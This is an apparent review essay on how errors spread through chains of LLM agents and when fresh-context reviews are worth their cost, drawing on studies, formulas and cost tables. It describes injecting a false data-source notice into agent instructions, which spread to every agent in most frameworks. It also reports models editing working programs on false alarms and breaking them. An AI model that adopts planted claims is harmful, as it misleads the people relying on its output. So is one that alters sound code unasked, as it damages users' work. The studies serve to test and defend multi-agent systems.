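The 11.1% figure includes questions where the message was right, so it understates the effect of a wrong one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, 100 of the messages were wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered correctly despite the error in 37 of those cases. In another 23, it followed the message even though it could solve the question alone.

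Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the overridden answers and found that in 77 of them (94%) the receiver had adopted the particular wrong answer in the message. If receivers had picked at random from five plausible wrong answers, about 20% would have matched, so confusion from extra text alone doesn't explain the errors. They also reversed the message's conclusion while keeping its format and its references to the evidence. Changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, and the opposite change raised it in all 11.

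Several obvious precautions did little. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output, or removing its source, made no detectable difference. Telling the receiver to prioritise the evidence didn't help. Asking it to reason step by step helped some models and hurt others. In 60 reasoning traces that two people annotated, the receivers almost always cited the relevant evidence but still gave the message's wrong answer.

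Having the receiver answer before it saw the message also did not protect it from wrong messages. This weakens the case for having a reviewer solve the problem before reading the draft, which the work on contextual drag had made plausible. An independent answer is useful only if it is preserved, because a model that then reads the message and gives the final answer may abandon a correct one. A program that compares the two answers and reports any difference would avoid that risk.

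The study tested only one handoff, always with complete evidence and short, checkable answers, which limits what it shows about longer chains. Most of the messages came from a weak model that got 61% of the database queries wrong. Stronger senders made fewer mistakes, so they misled the receivers less often, but their wrong answers could still override right ones.

### When later agents repair errors

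Messages also corrected mistakes. Across four of the benchmarks, Gong and colleagues' counts total 966 cases in which the receiver was wrong without the message. The message led it to the right answer in 202 of them. On the same benchmarks, messages changed 274 of 2,184 right answers to wrong ones. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the average effect of a message on a receiver with evidence was −0.6 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

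A message with a wrong conclusion can still help the agent that receives it. On one set of difficult questions, wrong messages from Kimi K2.6 raised the receiver's accuracy by 19.1 points on questions the receiver couldn't solve alone. The reasoning in those messages often contained the right answer. On questions the receiver could solve alone, wrong messages lowered its accuracy by 22.8 points.

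*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) reports a different kind of partial repair. Chains of three agents, built from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office. All the agents had the same background material and official statements, but the first agent also saw ten public comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each agent passed its stance, confidence and a short reason to the next, which was told to form its own judgment.

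The researchers compared these chains with matching ones in which no agent saw the comments. On a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), the comments moved the first agent by 0.171, the second by 0.105 and the third by 0.078. The third agent never saw the comments, but its shift was still 46% as large as the first agent's.

Withholding the comments from the later agents accounts for only part of that reduction, because the shift also shrank along the chain when every agent saw them. The later agents' shift averaged 0.091 without the comments and was just 0.032 higher with them, so withholding them removed about a quarter of the shift these agents would otherwise have shown. The 54% isn't a general rate either, since the shift fell by 29%, from 0.066 to 0.047, when the comments were slanted against recall.

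Most of the repair seems to come from the later agents rereading their own material. Hsu and colleagues knew what stance each model took on each case when it saw only the official evidence. In the 366 handoffs where the inherited stance differed from the receiver's own, the receiver moved an average of 24% of the way back towards its own, and it moved further when the two stances were further apart. Receivers copied the inherited stance exactly in 76% of cases when it came from the same model and 53% when it came from a different one, so changing models gave some protection. But moving back towards one's own stance is a repair only if that stance was sound, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it was on a political question with no agreed answer.

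The influence would also have been hard for a reviewer to detect by searching the transcript for borrowed claims. Only 4.9% of the agents' written reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, and the judgments in the rest shifted as well.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. In this study, chains of two or three models wrote about ten general subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original request and all the earlier answers. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, while 21.3% stayed false and 7.3% got worse.

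However, each model's average score matches the average for one position so closely that GPT-5.3 must have come first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third in every one of these chains. The falling score may therefore reflect which model wrote last. A smaller comparison that varied the order partly supports this. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. But the scores for chains ending with GPT-5.3 are still well below the 0.418 it averaged when it wrote first, so some of the repair is probably real.

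The improvement came with a slight drop in factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769. Some of the improvement came from deleting claims, including true ones. The topics also made errors easier to correct. A later model may have learned in training what DNA does, but it is unlikely to have learned an exact figure in a company's accounts.

### Arrangements other than a chain

Agents can work in a line, a star or a mesh. In a star, a central agent distributes work to the others and collects their results. In a mesh, all the agents read one another's messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks, two for each arrangement. They gave one agent a false but plausible notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it.

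In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the claim, even in some where one agent was a reviewer. In the chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached everyone soon after the central agent adopted it, and in the meshes it spread almost at once.

This experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was in the agent's instructions, which models have good reason to trust. When the experimenters inserted false claims into ordinary messages, few reached the final output, except in one setting where 46.7% did. Claims made to look credible reached it in most runs.

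Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula. If m of the agents that send messages to an agent have adopted the claim, and each has a probability β of passing it on in a given round, then

P(agent adopts the claim) = 1 − (1 − β)^m

For the mesh, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it, and an agent that hears it from three has a 75% chance. But all three may have got it from the same notice, in which case the extra reports add no evidence. In the financial chain, the percentage and the explanation likewise made the false figure seem better supported without adding evidence for it.

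The paper's early-warning rule is less convincing. It predicts that an error will spread when β × ρ(A) > δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim and ρ(A) is the spectral radius of a matrix recording who sends messages to whom. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is always 0, so the rule predicts that no error will spread, even though an error can plainly travel down such a chain.

### Where to put a check

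Singh and Pawar argue for checking as early in the chain as possible. They describe a false claim as passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived calculation, a narrative and finally an approved conclusion, which they call "invisible". They placed a program at each of the three handoffs between them that compared the figures with the correct values and passed corrections to the next agent. The escape probability is the share of false figures that a check fails to flag.

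| Check | False figures flagged, out of 346 | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 261 | 24.6% |
| After the analyst | 179 | 48.3% |
| After the writer | 37 | 89.3% |

They multiply these probabilities to predict how many false claims survive all three checks:

P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2%, which looks reasonably close, but the calculation is flawed. Its percentages are shares of all 346 figures, including those that were no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the figures were still in the writer's text, and the last check flagged 10.7%, so it missed a little over half of those it could have found, not 89.3%.

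The multiplication also assumes that each check has a new chance of catching a false figure. The first check flagged 261 figures and all three together flagged 266, so the later checks found only 5 of the 85 that the first had missed. The formula implies that they would find about 48. The program tended to miss the same figures each time, just as repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same errors.

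Singh and Pawar also tried a single check at the end. With no check, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the final report, and with a final check 58.4% did. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But this final check could only flag figures, while the earlier checks could also pass on corrections. Flagging alone can't lower the number of false figures in the report, so the 2.3-point difference is probably variation between runs. The experiment is good evidence for checking early and correcting the errors found, but it doesn't show how well a final check would work if it had the correct values and could send the report back.

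Checking early is still worthwhile. Before the analyst's calculation, a checker only has to compare one number with one line of a filing, whereas a later check has to find everything that depends on that number. Early checks don't always lead to a full correction. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the next agent removed the false value without inserting the right one, and the reports' average score for consistency was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with only a final check. But that score doesn't measure whether the figures are true, and the main benefit of early checks is fewer false figures. With them, 68.6% of reports contained none of the false figures, compared with 20.0%.

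In a star network, the central agent is the natural place for a check. Xie and colleagues found that a false claim spread to all the agents when it started there. When it started with one of the outer agents, it reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

A check also needs the power to block a message. Xie and colleagues built a defence that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it already confirmed, and returns contradictions to the sender. It kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was. Having each agent review its own message before sending it kept the claim out in only 32% of runs. When the defence could detect contradictions but not block messages, it succeeded in 3.1% of runs, barely above the 2.2% with no defence.

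Blocking has its own risk, because a check that is often wrong will remove good messages. Gong and colleagues' results allow a simple calculation. Let G be the accuracy gained by removing a wrong message and L the accuracy lost by removing a right one. If a detector flags some messages as wrong, removing them pays only when

share of flagged messages that are really wrong > L / (G + L)

For GPT-4o-mini on database queries, removing a wrong message gained 10.9 points (G) and removing a right one lost 20.7 (L), so at least 66% of the flagged messages had to be wrong for removal to help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector, 91.8% were. On another benchmark, removing a wrong message gained only 1.7 points and the threshold was 94%, but only 35.0% of the messages Gemini flagged were wrong. Most messages on that benchmark were right, and removing the flagged ones would have done more harm than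 good.

### Three ways to brief the next agent

A developer who is designing the financial chain could pass each agent everything (the filing, the earlier calculations and the earlier conclusions), only the previous agent's conclusions, or the filing without any earlier verdict. Gong and colleagues tested something close to all three on a single handoff. For DROP, a benchmark of questions about a passage, the receivers' accuracy was:

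| Receiver | Passage and message | Message only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8% | 86.0% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| GLM-5 | 92.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 92.5% | 90.0% | 94.2% |

When given only the message, all five models scored about the same, presumably because they mostly repeated it. Repeating the message works when the sender is usually right, and here it was right on 81.7% of the questions, but it means the second agent adds little as a check. The financial chain has the same weakness after its first handoff.

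Whether to include the message with the passage depends on the receiver. Here it helped GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek a lot and made little difference to GLM-5 and Qwen. On the other four benchmarks, it lowered the accuracy of Kimi, GLM-5 and Qwen in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 3.4 and 12.7 points. These three were generally better than the sender at answering from the evidence. So a capable reviewer may do better without a weaker agent's verdict, while a weak reviewer may lose useful help.

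How much a conclusion influences the next agent also depends on what it includes. Hsu and colleagues measured how far later agents in their chains drifted from the stance they took on the official evidence alone. The average drift was 0.097 when agents received the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason, 0.067 when they received only the reason, and 0.021 when they received only the stance and confidence. A bare verdict therefore had little influence on agents that had the evidence themselves. It would probably have more influence on an agent with no other information, such as the reviewer in the financial chain. Leaving out the reasoning would remove most of the slant, but it would also remove the right answers that a sender's reasoning sometimes contained in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

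The third design is only partly possible for a reviewer, because the reviewer has to read the report, which consists of conclusions. A developer can still leave out the analyst's assurances and any earlier approval, and give the reviewer the filing. A separate agent could also look up Boeing's cost of goods sold without seeing the report, as in Chain-of-Verification.

None of these five studies tests all three designs in the same multi-agent chain and measures the accuracy of the finished work. Gong and colleagues test only one handoff, and their messages always include some reasoning. Hsu and colleagues test longer chains, but they measure opinions instead of accuracy, and every agent has the official evidence. Singh and Pawar never give their reviewer the filings. Running their financial chain once with each design, using the same false figures and a reviewer that can send the report back,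 would fill much of this gap.

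## What isolation costs

The reviewer in the financial chain approved a false figure because its context did not include the filing. Any reviewer in a fresh context can lack information it needs. Omissions, where the author leaves out behaviour the user asked for, are especially hard to notice because the artifact contains no faulty line.

### Omissions in a finished patch

For *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues in ten Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, 76 of them because of an omission. One issue required the web framework Django to reject any value other than True or False for a search option. The agent added the check `not in (True, False)` and a test for it, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the check still lets 1 through.

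Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 reviewed patches from a set of 32 attempts without any record of the agent's work. Llama 3.1 8B approved all nine omissions in the set. GPT-4.1 caught 27%, which matches three of the set's eleven failures of all kinds. The researchers call this patch-only review, but the reviewers also had the text of the issue, so the stated requirements were not enough by themselves for these two models.

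Giving reviewers the full record of the agent's work did not solve the problem either. Qwen2.5 32B caught only 17% of the omissions with the full record, and none of the six reviewers achieved its best balance of detection and false alarms that way. A long record contains plausible steps and confident claims, and the reviewer still has to work out what is missing.

The researchers deleted one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions when given organised notes about the patch and 100% when the notes named the missing piece. Llama 3.1 8B went from 7% to 100%. Adding an empty section in the same format did not produce the gain. The experiment shows that a weak reviewer can confirm a specific omission once somebody points to it, which is much easier than finding one.

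Suppose the user had also asked for the business-day function to skip public holidays, and the agent forgot. A reviewer that receives only the function sees a weekday counter with nothing obviously missing. A reviewer that also has the original request can detect the omission, but still has to compare the request with the code point by point. The user can help by splitting the request into separate questions, such as whether the function skips 1 January, and including the output of a run on that date to show whether it does.

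Evidence has to be checked before it goes to the reviewer. Guo and colleagues also tried notes in which software listed the requirements, the changed code and possible gaps without verifying any of them. On the set of 32, GPT-4.1 then caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. When the reviewers received the official test results instead, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 of the other attempts correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 98% of the failures without a false alarm. Those results nearly revealed the answer, since the same tests had defined which patches were correct. The experiment still shows that a small model can use decisive evidence when someone can produce it.

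### The handoff model

A session that keeps its whole history avoids these gaps, but the history makes it less accurate. Anchan and Sen model this trade-off mathematically. A single agent's context grows with every step of a job, and so does its chance of failing the next step. A chain of agents avoids this growth because each agent starts from a short summary by the one before it, but the summary may leave out something that a later step needs.

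The model measures both costs in log-loss:

g(c) = −ln(1 − failure rate with c tokens of context)

Log-losses add when probabilities multiply, so the chance of completing every step is exp(−total log-loss). For small values, the log-loss is close to the failure rate. For example, a 5% failure rate gives a log-loss of 0.051.

Let c₀ be the length of the task description, k the number of tokens that each step adds, and s the length of a summary. The attention tax is the extra log-loss that a single agent incurs at step t because its context is longer than a fresh agent's:

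aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

The handoff tax, h, is the extra log-loss from working with a summary instead of the full history, after allowing for the difference in length. If a new agent takes over at every step, the advantage of splitting the job is

D(L) = (a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L) − (L − 1)h

Splitting wins when D(L) is positive. If log-loss rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, the average attention tax over steps 2 to L is λ(kL/2 − s). Setting this above h gives the condition

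L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. The log-loss is 0.002 + 0.000005c, the handoff tax is 0.02, and writing the summaries is free. All these values are invented. A fresh agent works with 1,700 tokens and fails about 1% of the time. By step 22, the single agent has 9,800 tokens and fails about 5% of the time. The threshold is

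2 × (0.02 + 0.000005 × 300) / (0.000005 × 400) = 0.043 / 0.002 = 21.5

Splitting should therefore begin to win at 22 steps, and adding up the log-losses confirms it.

| Steps | Single agent, total log-loss | Single agent, success | New agent every step, total log-loss | New agent every step, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.180 | 83.5% | 0.284 | 75.3% |
| 21 | 0.609 | 54.4% | 0.619 | 53.8% |
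| 22 | 0.660 | 51.7% | 0.650 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 2.900 | 5.5% | 1.504 | 22.2% |

Using a new agent for every transaction is wasteful because it incurs the handoff tax as often as possible. In a long job, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/λk), or about 4.5 here. With the same values, even a ten-step job succeeds more often when split between two five-step agents (85.4%) than when one agent does it all (83.5%).

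A review can be treated as one extra step with one handoff. With these values, a fresh reviewer does better if its context is more than 0.02 / 0.000005 = 4,000 tokens shorter than the original session. Song estimated the difference at about 45,000 tokens, which would reduce log-loss by 0.225. The handoff would cancel that reduction if the missing material spoiled about one review in five. This calculation accounts only for context length and ignores any bias towards the author's own work.

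### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen also ran a ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one but gave only its ID number, so the agent needed the amount from the earlier transaction. The researchers compared a single agent with a split system that used a new agent for every five transactions, on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They used the single agent's runs to measure how accuracy fell with context length, and a separate pool of ledgers to measure how much a handoff reduced accuracy. From these measurements, they calculated how often each system should succeed, and predicted that the split system would start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions.

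The table gives the share of 100 ledgers that each system completed correctly. It leaves out percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance was already wrong.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

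The split system did better than the single agent at all three lengths. It also got the final balance exactly right more often, at 64%, 18% and 10%, against 49%, 4% and 0%.

The experiment supports the direction of the predicted crossover better than its location, because all three tests lie beyond it. The uncertainty range for the location runs from 6 to 27 transactions. The researchers chose their method of analysis after the runs had finished, so the predictions were not strictly made in advance. The predictions for the single agent draw on the same runs as its observed results, so only the predictions for the five-step agents are a real test. The estimated handoff tax of 0.036 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

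The handoffs were also unusually easy. Each note included the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, and no transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so the experimenters could specify what the next agent would need. An author who briefs a reviewer seldom knows what the reviewer will need, because it may be a requirement the author forgot.

### How accuracy falls in a long context

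In the ledger experiment, the single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. Length was only part of the cause. Later steps also depended on earlier ones, and the context contained the agent's previous mistakes.

In an earlier test with the same model, Anchan and Sen measured the effect of length alone by putting up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% without the prose to 6.0% with the most. But the model more often failed to follow an instruction, given at the very start, to put the answer on a final line in a set format. The share of replies without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%.

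A main reason to keep the original session for review is that it contains the early requirements, such as the user's remark that the firm works on Saturdays. But the model may not use them. Repeating them in a fresh session puts them close to the question, so it is worth copying the requirements into the review request in either session.

The size of the decline varies with the model and the task. Anchan and Sen cite a 2025 test in which eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-context score at 32,000 tokens. Those models are now old, and gpt-oss-20b was never among the strongest. A model that uses a long context well would decline less, and the handoff would be harder to justify.

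### Why a summary can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue against splitting work at all. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M a message that an agent writes from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A message to the next agent can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. An agent with the full context could write the same message and then do whatever the next agent would have done with it, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the next agent's.

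Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a similar result in decision theory, according to Anchan and Sen's summary. A network of agents that receives no new outside evidence can't outperform one ideal decision-maker with the same information. Under log-loss, passing on a message M instead of the full history H increases the loss by I(Y; H | M), the information about the answer Y that H contains and M lacks.

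Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts. They gave single agents and five kinds of multi-agent system the same total allowance of reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while chains of agents averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6%, debate between agents 42.0%, and chains 38.7%. Chains scored higher than single agents with 100 tokens, but that allowance is too small for useful reasoning.

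The paper's error analysis shows one way a chain loses information. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain got 124 questions wrong that the single agent answered correctly. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared somewhere in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

The theorem compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the message. A real model may use a long context poorly and a short one well, so it can do better with less information. Tran and Kiela state this condition and tested it by damaging the context that Qwen3 30B received. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the chain did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent still did better.

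That last result counts against isolation, because irrelevant text is more like an ordinary long conversation than random tokens are. But it comes from one model answering short questions, whereas the decline in the ledger experiment came from tens of thousands of tokens of related work.

The handoff formula is consistent with both positions. If λ is zero, a longer context does no harm, and splitting the job is never better, however long the job is. If λ is positive and the linear trend continues, splitting is better once the job is long enough. So the two sides disagree about how well a given model uses a long context, which developers can measure.

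The theorem also implies that a fresh session gives a reviewer no new information about an artifact. Running the function on a Saturday would provide some, but a reviewer can do that in the old session too.

### Tokens, caches and delay

A model has to process its whole context again at every call unless the service has stored the earlier computation. In the ledger experiment with 100 transactions, the single agent processed 2.0 million input tokens per ledger, while the isolated five-step agents processed 0.2 million, about a tenth as many.

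A service with prompt caching can charge less when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, because it reuses its work on that text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at about one-tenth of the standard rate and the reduction in delay at up to 80%. *TripleKV* (2026) cites a study showing that 84.6% to 99.5% of the input tokens in agents' work can come from the cache if it has enough room. The lower price reflects a real saving in computation. In tests on a small model, *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) found that reusing a stored context took 9 to 50 times less computation than processing it again.

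If caching at one-tenth of the price had worked perfectly for both ledger systems, the tenfold difference in input would have become roughly a fourfold difference in cost. *Context Has a Price* (2026) gives a formula for such comparisons, which in words is

cost = uncached input + r × cached input + w × output

Here r is the price of a cached input token and w is the price of an output token, both relative to the price of an uncached input token. With r = 0.1 and Song's estimates of 50,000 tokens for the old session and 5,000 for the new one, the input for a review costs the following, as a multiple of the price of one uncached input token.

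| Review | First call | Each later call |
|---|---|---|
| Old session, still in the cache | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Old session, no longer in the cache | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| New session with 5,000 tokens | 5,000 | 500 |
| New session with 20,000 tokens of artifact and files | 20,000 | 2,000 |

In this example, a single call costs the same in a new session as in the old one, because the shorter context exactly offsets the lost cache. If the reviewer also has to read project files, the first call in the new session costs four times as much. But a reviewer that runs code and opens files makes many calls. Ignoring any text added in later calls, ten calls cost 38,000 units in the new session, even with the project files, and 50,000 in the old one. Reviewing in place is therefore cheaper mainly when the review is short and the reviewer would otherwise have to reread a lot of material.

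Deleting the misleading reasoning from the old session can cost more than opening a new one. As *Context Has a Price* explains, changing an earlier part of the prompt makes the cache useless for everything after the change. If the user removes a remark 10,000 tokens into the 50,000-token session, the service has to process nearly 40,000 tokens again at full price. Fresh reviewers can share a cache, however, if each prompt begins with the same requirements and artifact and ends with a different question.

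*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching with three large providers on long agent tasks and found that caching the full context could make responses slower. Caching only the stable instructions at the start gave more consistent benefits.

Xiang and colleagues measured the cost of a whole review when they had Claude and Codex check their own and each other's programs.

| Author | Reviewer | Added cost per problem | Added time | Net change in correct programs, out of 116 |
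|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | $0.12 | 29 seconds | +15 |
| Codex | Claude | $0.25 | 74 seconds | +21 |
| Claude | Claude | $0.16 | 50 seconds | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | $0.16 | 32 seconds | −10 |

Compared with no review, each additional correct program cost about $0.95 when Codex reviewed its own work and about $1.40 when Claude reviewed it. The programs were short, and a reviewer would have more to read in a large project.

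### False alarms and damaged work

For most users, $0.95 is a small price for a working program. Complaints about sound work can cost much more, because somebody has to investigate each one.

Guo and colleagues tested a review system that could work without the official tests. It first ran automatic checks, including generated tests, which it used only if they failed on the original code. Llama 3.1 8B then judged the cases that these checks couldn't settle. On 121 attempts, the system rejected 76% of the failures and 66% of the acceptable patches. About 68 rejections were justified and about 21 were not, so a rejection was correct 76% of the time. Assuming that every patch was faulty would have been right almost as often, since 74% of all the attempts were failures.

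The reviewer caused 19 of the 21 unjustified rejections. The generated tests were more useful, but only when a patch failed them. A patch that failed its generated test was faulty 82% of the time, but one that passed was acceptable only 30% of the time, because many tests covered just part of the required behaviour.

A false alarm does more damage if an agent acts on it without checking. Xiang and colleagues cite work by Jin and Chen (2026) on "overcorrection", the tendency of language models to find fault with code that meets its requirements. In Xiang and colleagues' own examples, Claude changed how one of its own working programs handled a boundary case, and Codex removed a guard that protected one of its programs from an unusual input. Both programs then failed.

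A reviewer that only reports problems can't break anything directly, as long as the user confirms each report before anyone edits the code.

### When a fresh review is worth buying

*Position* (2026), a paper on decision-making by AI agents, gives the general rule from Bayesian decision theory: acquire more information only when its expected value exceeds its cost. For a choice between reviewing in the old session and in a new one, the rule becomes

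net gain per artifact = (1 − p) × d × V − p × f × W − R

As before, p is the share of artifacts that are correct. The fresh reviewer detects an extra share d of the wrong artifacts and flags an extra share f of the correct ones. Catching an error now instead of later saves V, dealing with one false alarm costs W, and running the review costs an extra R.

Suppose an agent writes 100 functions, 80 of them correct. A review in the old session would catch 30% of the errors and a fresh review 48%, so d is 0.18. The fresh reviewer also flags 15% of the correct functions instead of 5%, so f is 0.10. An error that gets through costs $40 to fix later, a false alarm costs $8 in developer time, and the fresh review costs an extra $0.12 per function. The detection rates and the $40 and $8 figures are invented. The $0.12 is what Codex's review of its own work cost in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues.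 It probably overstates the extra cost here, because a review in the old session isn't free either.

The fresh review catches 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 more errors, which saves $144. It raises 80 × 0.10 = 8 more false alarms, which cost $64, and running it costs $12. The net gain is $68 for the 100 functions. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Saved on errors | Cost of false alarms and damage | Cost of running the review | Net gain |
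|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $144 | $64 | $12 | $68 |
| An error costs $20 | $72 | $64 | $12 | −$4 |
| 95 of the 100 functions are correct | $36 | $76 | $12 | −$52 |
| A quarter of the false alarms lead to a broken function | $144 | $144 | $12 | −$12 |
| A false alarm costs $1 | $144 | $8 | $12 | $124 |

With the original detection rates and prices, the review pays for itself once an error costs more than about $21. That threshold rises quickly as the author gets better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct functions to flag by mistake. If 95 of the 100 functions are correct, the threshold is about $98. A fresh review of a strong model's routine work may therefore lose money even if the reviewer is better than the author at finding errors.

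The price of tokens makes little difference in any of these cases. Even a free review would lose money on the 95% author. But if false alarms cost $1 each, the 9.5 extra ones would cost $9.50 instead of $76, and the $52 loss would become a $14.50 gain.
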